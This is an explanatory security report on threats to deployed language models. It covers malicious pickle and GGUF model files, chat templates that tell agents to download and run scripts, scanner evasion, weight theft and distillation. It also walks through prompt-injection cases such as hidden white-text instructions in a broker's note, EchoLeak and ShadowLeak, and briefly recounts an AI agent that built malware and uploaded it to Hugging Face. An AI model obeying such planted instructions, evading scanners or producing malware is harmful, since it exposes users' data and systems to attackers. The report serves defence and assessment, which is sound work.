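Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out. These instructions can import and call any Python function. This is convenient for unusual models, which may need functions from their own libraries to rebuild them, but it also lets an attacker call `os.system` to run an operating system command. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model.

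*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. About 21% offered no other format.

Hubs scan uploads for calls to functions listed as dangerous. An attacker can evade the scan by using an unlisted function or by calling a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built one model using each method, and both got past two leading scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged as unsafe. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in an industry catalogue of such attacks, notes that even a broken pickle file can run malicious code. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report, and its scanner now detects threats in broken files.

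Scanners still miss some malicious files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), an independent researcher's report from March, describes a fake language model that was downloaded 108 times in three days. Every scanner had either passed it or not yet checked it. The file was only 10.2 KB, far too small for a language model, so a size check would have exposed it.

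A restricted loader permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for building models, now uses one by default. But 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled contained a model that it would reject, and some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models work. Kellas and colleagues' tool uses each library's source code to build a separate approved list for it. The tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their test, but failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

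The simplest remedy is a file format that can't express such instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Its loader also rejects files with bytes left over, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. An operator can accept only safetensors files, or convert pickle files on an isolated machine before using them.

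Several recent attacks, though, used the other files a model needs besides its weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release. The copy came with instructions to run a script, which on Windows fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked machine-generated.

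In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code runs before the loader reads any weights if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. An AI agent had made the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's access keys. JFrog found no sign of other victims.

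GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, is vulnerable in a different way, through the chat template. This short program, stored with the model, combines the system prompt, earlier messages and the user's question into the text the model receives, and it can add text that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models that use this attack. Loading them doesn't start the malware. They had 2,428 downloads in total, though the number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a file several times.

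In two of the five models, the attacker had hidden a remote-control program for Windows after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders don't read. Days later, the attacker changed both chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command extracted and started the hidden program. The template in the other three models contained instructions, activated by a trigger phrase, for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file, so switching formats doesn't remove this risk. But reviewers can read a template because, unlike the weights, it is text.

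### What a signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with several kinds of signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore, a service for signing software, as follows:

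1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the chat template.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It identifies the developer, or the developer's training system, to Sigstore and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
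5. It records the signature and certificate in a log, where the company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.
6. The user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the developer the user named.

The last step works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Whoever published the fake OpenAI release could have signed it under their own name, and only a user who checked for OpenAI's signature would have noticed. A developer can also sign a pickle file that contains malware.

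*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that signatures often cover a model's weights but not its templates and settings, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to verify those signatures manually on download.

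Quantisation leaves a bigger gap in signing. Developers sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a smaller quantised copy made by somebody else. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature only proves who made it, not that it faithfully reproduces the original. A user could check this by repeating the quantisation and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough information to repeat the quantisation.

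The trouble is mostly poor record-keeping. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight quantised files on a standard PC processor. They first had to supply two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the recipe for each part of the model. For now, the firm would do better to download the signed original and quantise it itself, then compute and sign new hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that new hashes are necessary after every fine-tuning or quantisation.

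Keeping an approved copy in-house would also have protected the firm from the GGUF attacker who changed the templates days after uploading the models. Those changes would not have reached the firm's copy, and SI-7(1) checks would have caught any later substitution.

### Genuine files with poisoned behaviour

A model may have a backdoor even if its signature is valid, its format is safe and the firm quantised it itself. An employee of the developer may have planted the backdoor, or the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data. Repeating the quantisation does not help. Liu and Tsai explicitly exclude this case because a faithful copy of a poisoned model is also poisoned.

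Fine-tuning on the firm's letters probably won't remove the backdoor, because backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining could survive later training on clean data. If the firm uses LoRA, the poisoned weights won't change at all.

All the hub attacks described above used code, scripts or templates, and none used poisoned weights. Attackers may prefer easier methods, but malware is also much easier to recognise than a poisoned model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that public models are clean. The firm should test the exact version that it plans to run, and limit what that version can do in case the tests miss something.

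### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets an exact copy of the model without its output filter, query limits or logs. The thief can train away its refusals and spend as long as they like trying to extract the letters it memorised during training.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined this risk for developers of the most advanced models in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, says the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels:

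| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

The investment firm doesn't need SL5, since no intelligence service would give top priority to a model of the firm's writing style. Criminals and disloyal employees might well want its clients' data, which suggests aiming for something like SL3. That level may not remain enough. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which builds on the RAND report, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources.

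*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into an SP 800-53 overlay, so a private group has published an AI overlay before NIST has. This first version has 43 controls in 10 families and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to developers' know-how. It lists 44 ways to attack and defines five levels of its own. Someone can give away know-how in a short conversation, so guarding a file doesn't protect it.

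Large weight files are slow to steal if the server's outgoing traffic is limited. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB, while a chatbot's answer might be 4 KB. If a thousand analysts each receive 100 answers a day, the server sends out about 400 MB of text daily. Copying the model out at that rate would take 350 days, or about 88 if the thief first quantised it to 4 bits per weight. An operator applying SC-7(10) could therefore cap outgoing traffic at a few times its normal volume without inconveniencing users.

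The cap does little to protect a firm that has fine-tuned a public model with LoRA. Anyone can download the original 140 GB, so only the added weights are secret. A million of them at 16 bits take up 2 MB, less than many photographs, and they may contain memorised client data. The firm has to protect them instead by restricting which destinations the server can reach and who can read the file.

### Copying a model through its answers

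An attacker can also learn about a model by querying it. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI production models for less than $20, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. That layer, a matrix W, turns an internal list of numbers h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

In one of the models, h had 2,048 numbers, while the vocabulary had tens of thousands of tokens. The lists of scores could therefore vary in only 2,048 independent directions, however many prompts the researchers sent. After collecting enough lists, they could work out the number 2,048 and then W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The method revealed none of the earlier layers. It depended on settings that let users see and adjust token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the method harder to use.

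In distillation, an imitator collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them, without recovering any of the strong model's weights. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters notes that distillation can transfer selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities, and that it isn't illegal.

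On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that they shared premium subscriptions among developers, used resellers that hide where requests come from, and switched routes whenever a provider blocked one.

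The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later, so at least this detail can't be right as written. The general accusation has more support. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each complained of distillation in February, and that Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese labs. However, all three companies compete with those labs.

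China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI had not replied to the Associated Press.

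Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could reach within weeks, so a limit on each account isn't enough. A provider has to compare accounts to detect the campaign, and the agencies want providers to share what they find. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum.

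The agencies also suggest that a provider could vary its answers to suspected accounts, limit the depth of the model's reasoning, or switch the accounts to a weaker model without telling them. These responses could hurt innocent customers. An operator whose chatbot runs day and night through one busy account shows some of the same warning signs. If the provider wrongly suspects that operator, its users could get worse answers with no explanation, which harms integrity. The operator should ask for a contract term that requires notice before any such change.

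### Who can apply each control

An operator that downloads a model can apply all of these controls itself, but one that pays for a hosted model has to leave most of them to the provider and ask for evidence that they are in place.

| Control | Operator with its own copy | Operator using a hosted model | Evidence to ask of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-3 (supply chain controls) | Approves each source, format and chat template | Approves the provider | Where the model and its components came from |
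| SR-11 (component authenticity) | Verifies the signature against the expected developer | Can't check the weights | The exact model version, and how the provider verified it |
| SI-7(1) (integrity checks) | Checks hashes of every model file at each load | Checks only its own prompts and settings | When checks run, and how customers learn of changes |
| SC-28 (protection of stored information) | Encrypts stored weights | Protects its own copy of any training data | An audit report that covers stored weights, including customers' fine-tuned ones |
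| SC-7(10) (preventing removal of data) | Limits destinations and outgoing volume | Can't limit the provider's traffic | Date and result of the last test |
| AC-6 (least privilege) | Restricts who can copy or replace weights | Restricts who can use the account or start fine-tuning | How many people can copy the weights, and who reviews the list |
| Query limits | Sets them for each user | Sets them for each user | Limits across accounts, and what happens to suspected ones |

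An overlay should mention that encryption under SC-28 protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but not if an intruder takes over the program that runs the model. That program has to decrypt the weights, so the intruder can copy them. AC-6 is therefore more important on the server that runs the model than anywhere else.

The SP 800-53 catalogue doesn't fully cover the last row. Open Security Architecture, which has compared the catalogue with the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls, finds that it has nothing specific to AI interfaces, such as rate limits for model queries, and only partly covers model integrity, which in the Alliance's version includes signing. One SP 800-53 control, CM-14, blocks the installation of software and firmware that an organisation specifies unless they have a recognised signature. An overlay could state that the specified software includes model weights and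 templates.

A hosted model may run on machines that the provider rents from a third company. NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, divides responsibility among the data-centre company, its tenants and the model's owner, although according to Mondaq it focuses mostly on the data-centre company. The firm should therefore ask whether an audit report covers the rented machines as well as the provider's own offices.

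Even a good audit report describes the provider's procedures on particular dates, and can't show which model answered a question this morning. Some processors can produce a signed statement of which program ran on which inputs, which is much better evidence if the provider offers it. Without such statements, the firm can ask the model the same fifty questions every week and compare the answers. If the answers suddenly shifted, the firm would know that something had changed and could ask the provider what.

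## Instructions hidden in prompts and retrieved documents

A single paragraph of text can make an operator lose control of a model, even if the operator has checked every file of the model. This attack, called prompt injection, is direct when the text comes from the user and indirect when it is in a document, email or web page that the application fetches.

Direct injection should be a minor risk for a staff assistant. An analyst who gets the investment firm's assistant to ignore its system prompt gains only what the assistant can reach and the analyst can't. That is almost nothing if the application checks the analyst's own rights before it fetches a file, as AC-3 requires. But if only a sentence in the system prompt keeps the analyst out of another team's files, the analyst could gain a lot, so an overlay should forbid operators from relying on the prompt for access control. Current models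 also resist direct attacks well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, states that the model resisted 99.99% of automated attempts to override instructions that rank above the user's.

Indirect injection is more dangerous, because the attacker can be a stranger and the user has done nothing wrong.

### From an inbox to an answer

Suppose an unknown broker emails the firm a research note about ACME. A mail rule saves the note in the research folder, and the search program indexes it overnight. Most of the note is accurate, but one paragraph, in white type on a white page, contains instructions for an AI assistant.

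Three weeks later, an analyst asks the assistant how much debt ACME has. The search program picks the broker's note because it discusses ACME's debt, and the white paragraph enters the context with the rest of the note. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the damage depends on what they are.

Hidden instructions compromise integrity if they make the model leave out a loan or recommend the shares. The analyst sees a wrong answer that looks like any other. The instructions compromise availability if they make the assistant reply that it has no information, or produce output that the next program can't read. If a note containing such instructions turns up in every search about ACME, it could stop the assistant from answering any question about ACME.

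A breach of confidentiality takes two more steps. The model has to fetch something private, such as client holdings, and the data then has to reach the broker, for example in an email that the assistant sends or in a web address that the analyst's software loads automatically. An assistant that can't send anything outside the firm can't leak data to the broker, though its answers can still be wrong.

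*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured three kinds of damage in models that turn documents into industrial paperwork, such as customs classifications and quality inspections. In 3,000 trials with an injection in the document, the injection succeeded 65.1% of the time. Injections meant to falsify the result worked most often, in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the task. Those meant to leak data or break the output's format worked in 61% to 71%. A firm that acts on its assistant's answers may be more likely to suffer from an unnoticed change to a figure than from stolen data, which gets a lot of attention in published work on injection.

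### False facts need different controls

The broker could have left out the white paragraph and printed a false debt figure instead. The assistant would repeat the figure while working as its operator intended. The two attacks differ in their effect on a careful analyst reading the same page, who would also be misled by the false figure but would ignore a paragraph addressed to a machine.

Planting false facts takes very few documents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five texts for each target question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. The attacker in this test couldn't see inside the search program. Each planted text had to rank highly in a search for the question and lead the model to the false answer. As with the 250 poisoned training documents, the amount of clean data offers little protection, here because the search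 program discards nearly all of it before the model sees anything.

According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, aims to be more practical. An operator could defend against the simpler attack by capping how many passages any one outside source can contribute to an answer. If the assistant retrieves ten passages and takes at most two from each source, the broker would have to pose as several sources to supply most of the passages about a well-covered company, but two passages would be enough for a company that the store mentions only once.

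The main controls against false facts restrict what enters the document store. AC-6 (least privilege) can limit who and what may add documents, and the mail rule in the example clearly has more privilege than it needs. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources. If the firm wants outside research, the assistant can name the source and date of every figure, so that an analyst notices when a figure for ACME's debt comes from an unknown broker rather than ACME. Filtering the text is less effective. *PoisonedRAG* tested rewording and a check for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and found both insufficient.

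Scanners for injected instructions won't catch a false number in a document, because it contains no instruction. Approving every document in the store won't protect an assistant that also reads incoming email. An overlay that listed only one control for "malicious documents" would leave one of these gaps open.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the company Aim Security demonstrated, from start to finish, how an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the flaw, EchoLeak, combined an email from an outsider, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a path for outgoing requests. Without the victim clicking on anything, the email made Copilot retrieve other data and encode it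 in a request that the attacker could observe.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data was sent out only if the victim clicked the link. A researcher discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attack on a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that this kind of attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how often criminals carry it out.

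*EchoLeak* (2025), a research account of the flaw, explains that the attack evaded Microsoft's detector for injected prompts and sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the application was allowed to contact. This matters for SC-7 (boundary protection) because a list of approved destinations fails if one of them forwards requests elsewhere.

Attacks on hosted agents can also be harder for a firm to detect. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so a firm that monitored its own network and browsers might have seen no sign of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and a fix followed in August, with no evidence of real victims. A firm that uses such an agent has to either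 get the provider to restrict which addresses the agent can contact or disconnect the inbox from the agent.

### Success rates on current models

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents. Its benchmark replays the attacks that worked on many models. A successful attack makes an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or transferring money. The score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, report results on almost the same set of attacks.

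| Model | Attacks in the set | Safeguards against injection | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | None specific to injection | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | None specific to injection | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | Any that the public service applies | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not stated | 27.0% |

Most other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%, so the choice of model makes a large difference. The type of work matters too. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model was operating a graphical desktop, 0.3% when it was coding, and never when it was calling tools. A staff assistant that searches a document store is closest to the tool-calling case.

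In 23% of the runs, another of Anthropic's safety systems passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found the two models about equally resistant, but an operator that picks a model for its injection score may get answers from a different one.

The benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker then made 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. The models in this table all reasoned before acting. The "probes" are detectors that scan incoming text.

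| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the first test and worse on the second. Anthropic describes the second test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who in real life rarely knows the target's set-up and risks discovery with each attempt. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ranking reverses. An operator that had seen only one of the tables would have picked a different model depending on which table it was.

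In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra on 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may have learned from similar ones.

Smaller models aren't always more vulnerable to hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, though it trailed Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A less capable model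 may be compromised less often partly because it fails to carry out the attacker's task. The measured rate also depends on the counting method; averaged over all the models, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of runs as compromised, while automatic checks counted 15.4%.

These rates and the 65.1% for industrial paperwork are well above the best rates from the laboratories. Older models and different tasks explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that developers train hardest against blatant attacks, such as an email asking for a month of private messages, while an instruction to alter one value in a table looks much like the rest of the document.

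### Marking, training and detecting

The weakest defence is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data, which Microsoft calls spotlighting. An attacker who can guess the markers can forge a closing marker that makes the passage seem to end early. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports that Anthropic advises tagging pasted text with a random identifier as one of several layers of protection.

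*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested marking against attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Marking lowered the attack success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, from 20.6% to 18.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Sonnet 4.5. It made no difference for Kimi K2.5 (17.4% and 17.5%). Without an attack, all four models completed slightly more of their tasks with marking than without it. Marking is therefore worth using, since it seems to have no downside, but an assessor shouldn't give an operator much credit for it.

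Training the model to resist injections works better. The developer generates many injections and trains the model to keep to the user's request, so that it learns to rank instructions by their source. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with Gemini, using an automated attacker to write the injections. SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario then fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) combines training with marking by teaching a model to read the contents of a "data" block without following any instructions in it.

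The operator of a hosted model can't apply this defence itself, but it can choose a model that has had such training. An overlay could naturally use SA-4 (acquisition process), the catalogue's control for buying systems, to require the developer's injection test results and the test conditions.

A detector is a separate program that looks for injections. One kind scans retrieved text before the model acts on it, and another checks the model's proposed action. Anthropic uses both in its coding product, and an attack has to get past both to succeed. The protection a detector gives depends heavily on its quality, so an operator's claim to have one doesn't show that it works well. When Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent with an attacker that combined known techniques, 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved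 ones.

### Input validation becomes an estimate

Ordinary software can satisfy SI-10 (information input validation) with a fixed rule. In NIST's example, a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so the program rejects "387" and "abc" every time. An assessor can confirm this quickly.

No definition reliably separates injected instructions from ordinary text in a retrieved document. "Forward a copy to the address below" could be an injection or a normal sentence in a contract. A detector therefore has to score each passage and block those above a threshold, so it will miss some attacks and block some genuine passages. If a thousand analysts each ask 100 questions a day and the assistant retrieves five passages per question, the detector scans 500,000 passages daily. Wrongly blocking 0.1% of them would remove 500 genuine passages a day, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would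 remove even more.

The operator therefore has to estimate how many attacks will succeed, which depends heavily on the conditions. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

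Those figures also show why nobody can calculate the risk of a long attack from the rate for one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 25 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁵ ≈ 0.993

In fact, even 200 attempts didn't get that far, presumably because some scenarios break after a few attempts and others almost never do. The detectors in Anthropic's coding test had a similarly uneven effect, cutting successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78% but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%. They therefore did less to stop a persistent attacker than the 78% figure suggests.

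The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios with Claude Opus 5. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

An overlay could keep SI-10 but change what it requires. The parameter would be a maximum injection success rate over a stated number of attempts, tested on the operator's own type of task and current model version, along with a maximum rate of wrongly blocked text. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing injection is impossible in general, although defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If that is right, no operator can set the maximum success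 rate at zero.

### Designs that assume the model will be misled

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, decides which actions to take before any untrusted text arrives, and then tracks where each piece of data came from. It doesn't try to make the model more resistant to hidden instructions. If an analyst writes, "Email Dana in compliance the net income from ACME's latest results," CaMeL plans the lookup and the email before it reads the results.

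1. A planning model receives the analyst's request and a list of available tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that finds the latest results, extracts the net income and emails it to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the search tool returns a document, the interpreter labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model reads the document and returns the net income. This model has no tools. If the document contains an instruction to send out client holdings, the model may well be fooled, but all it can do is return a wrong value.
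4. The interpreter gives that value the same labels as the document it came from.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a written policy. The policy might require that the recipient's address came from the analyst or the staff directory, and that the recipient is entitled to everything in the message. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the analyst.

The injected text can't add a step because the plan already exists, and it can't change the recipient without failing the policy check. These are conventional rules that an assessor can read and test, and they don't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the document.

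CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, which cover areas such as email, banking and travel, with a guarantee that injected text couldn't break the policy. An agent with no such protection completed 84%. A loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a firm that handles client money, but the loss would be larger in some jobs than in others. For example, if an analyst asks the assistant to do whatever is on the list in a manager's email, the planning model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to see the list.

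The guarantee covers only actions, so the broker's note could still make the assistant email Dana a false figure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's programs, which use a restricted form of Python, are hard to analyse in advance and that this prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if a policy requires the analyst to approve every email, analysts will soon approve emails without reading them.

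Microsoft has a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically, by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

In the catalogue, CaMeL's labels and policies correspond to AC-4 (information flow enforcement), and especially to AC-4(1), which bases decisions on attributes attached to the information, its source and its destination. No baseline includes AC-4(1), so an overlay for assistants that can send or change things should add it. Taking all tools away from the model that reads documents is an application of AC-6 (least privilege). SC-7 (boundary protection) is still necessary but not sufficient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the firm permits outgoing email, an injection can make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message.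 A network control would let the message through because email is a permitted service, but a check under AC-4 can detect that it would send client holdings to an unknown recipient.

An assistant that only summarises and analyses documents, as in NIST's planned use case, may not need a defence as elaborate as CaMeL. The firm can leave out every tool that sends or changes something, and use SC-7 to limit the server's connections to the document store and the model. It should also stop the display from loading remote images or showing links from retrieved text, since both can leak data. Amazon stopped rendering links in its Q assistant for this reason, and Google removes suspicious URLs from Gemini's output. With these limits, the broker's white paragraph could still spoil the answer about ACME's debt, but it would not send any client's holdings outside the firm.

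## Leaks of conversations, documents and logs

An assistant can also reveal confidential files that contain no planted instructions. An analyst may ask an ordinary question and get an answer drawn from a file they have no right to open. A stranger may find the conversation through a search engine months later.

### Search that ignores permissions

An indexing program makes documents searchable by reading each one, splitting it into passages, and storing a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. The program often runs under an account with broad access so that it doesn't miss files. The index then contains passages from every document in the firm, and the search program ranks them by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking.

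In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested document search with three invented departments that had 100 documents each. When a user from one department asked about another's documents, the search returned at least one forbidden passage 98% to 100% of the time. It never did so when a permission check was built into the search. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a process that took several seconds.

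The timing of the check matters. Suppose Mara, an analyst, and Tom, who runs human resources, both use the investment firm's assistant. The store holds three documents.

| Document | Mara may open it | Tom may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes |
| Research note on ACME | Yes | No |
| Plan to cut the research team from twelve people to eight | No | Yes |

Mara asks whether the research team will change next year, and the plan best matches her question. If the application checks permissions before retrieval, it looks up Mara's rights and searches only the handbook and the research note. The model never receives the plan, so it can't reveal the plan's contents however she words the question. When Tom asks the same question, the search covers the handbook and the plan, and he gets a correct answer.

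If the application checks only after generation, the search covers all three documents and the model writes, "Yes, a third of the analysts are due to leave." A program then has to decide whether Mara may read that sentence. Looking for copied text won't help, because the sentence shares no phrase with the plan. A second model might recognise the source, but not every time. The application could block any answer for which the search had returned a forbidden document, but Mara would lose many harmless answers. She could also infer from a refusal here that a restricted document about her team exists.

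*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an output filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped all copying of longer passages. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

Some applications check the user's permissions after the search but before passing the results to the model. That would keep forbidden documents from the model, but they can still crowd permitted ones out of the search results. In a test by Arceo and Narsing, the system fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then discarded the forbidden ones. With 100 passages in the store, it found all the relevant ones that the user was allowed to see. With 50,000, it found 0.2% of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this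 method as insufficient on its own, because if the filter fails once, the model receives the forbidden document.

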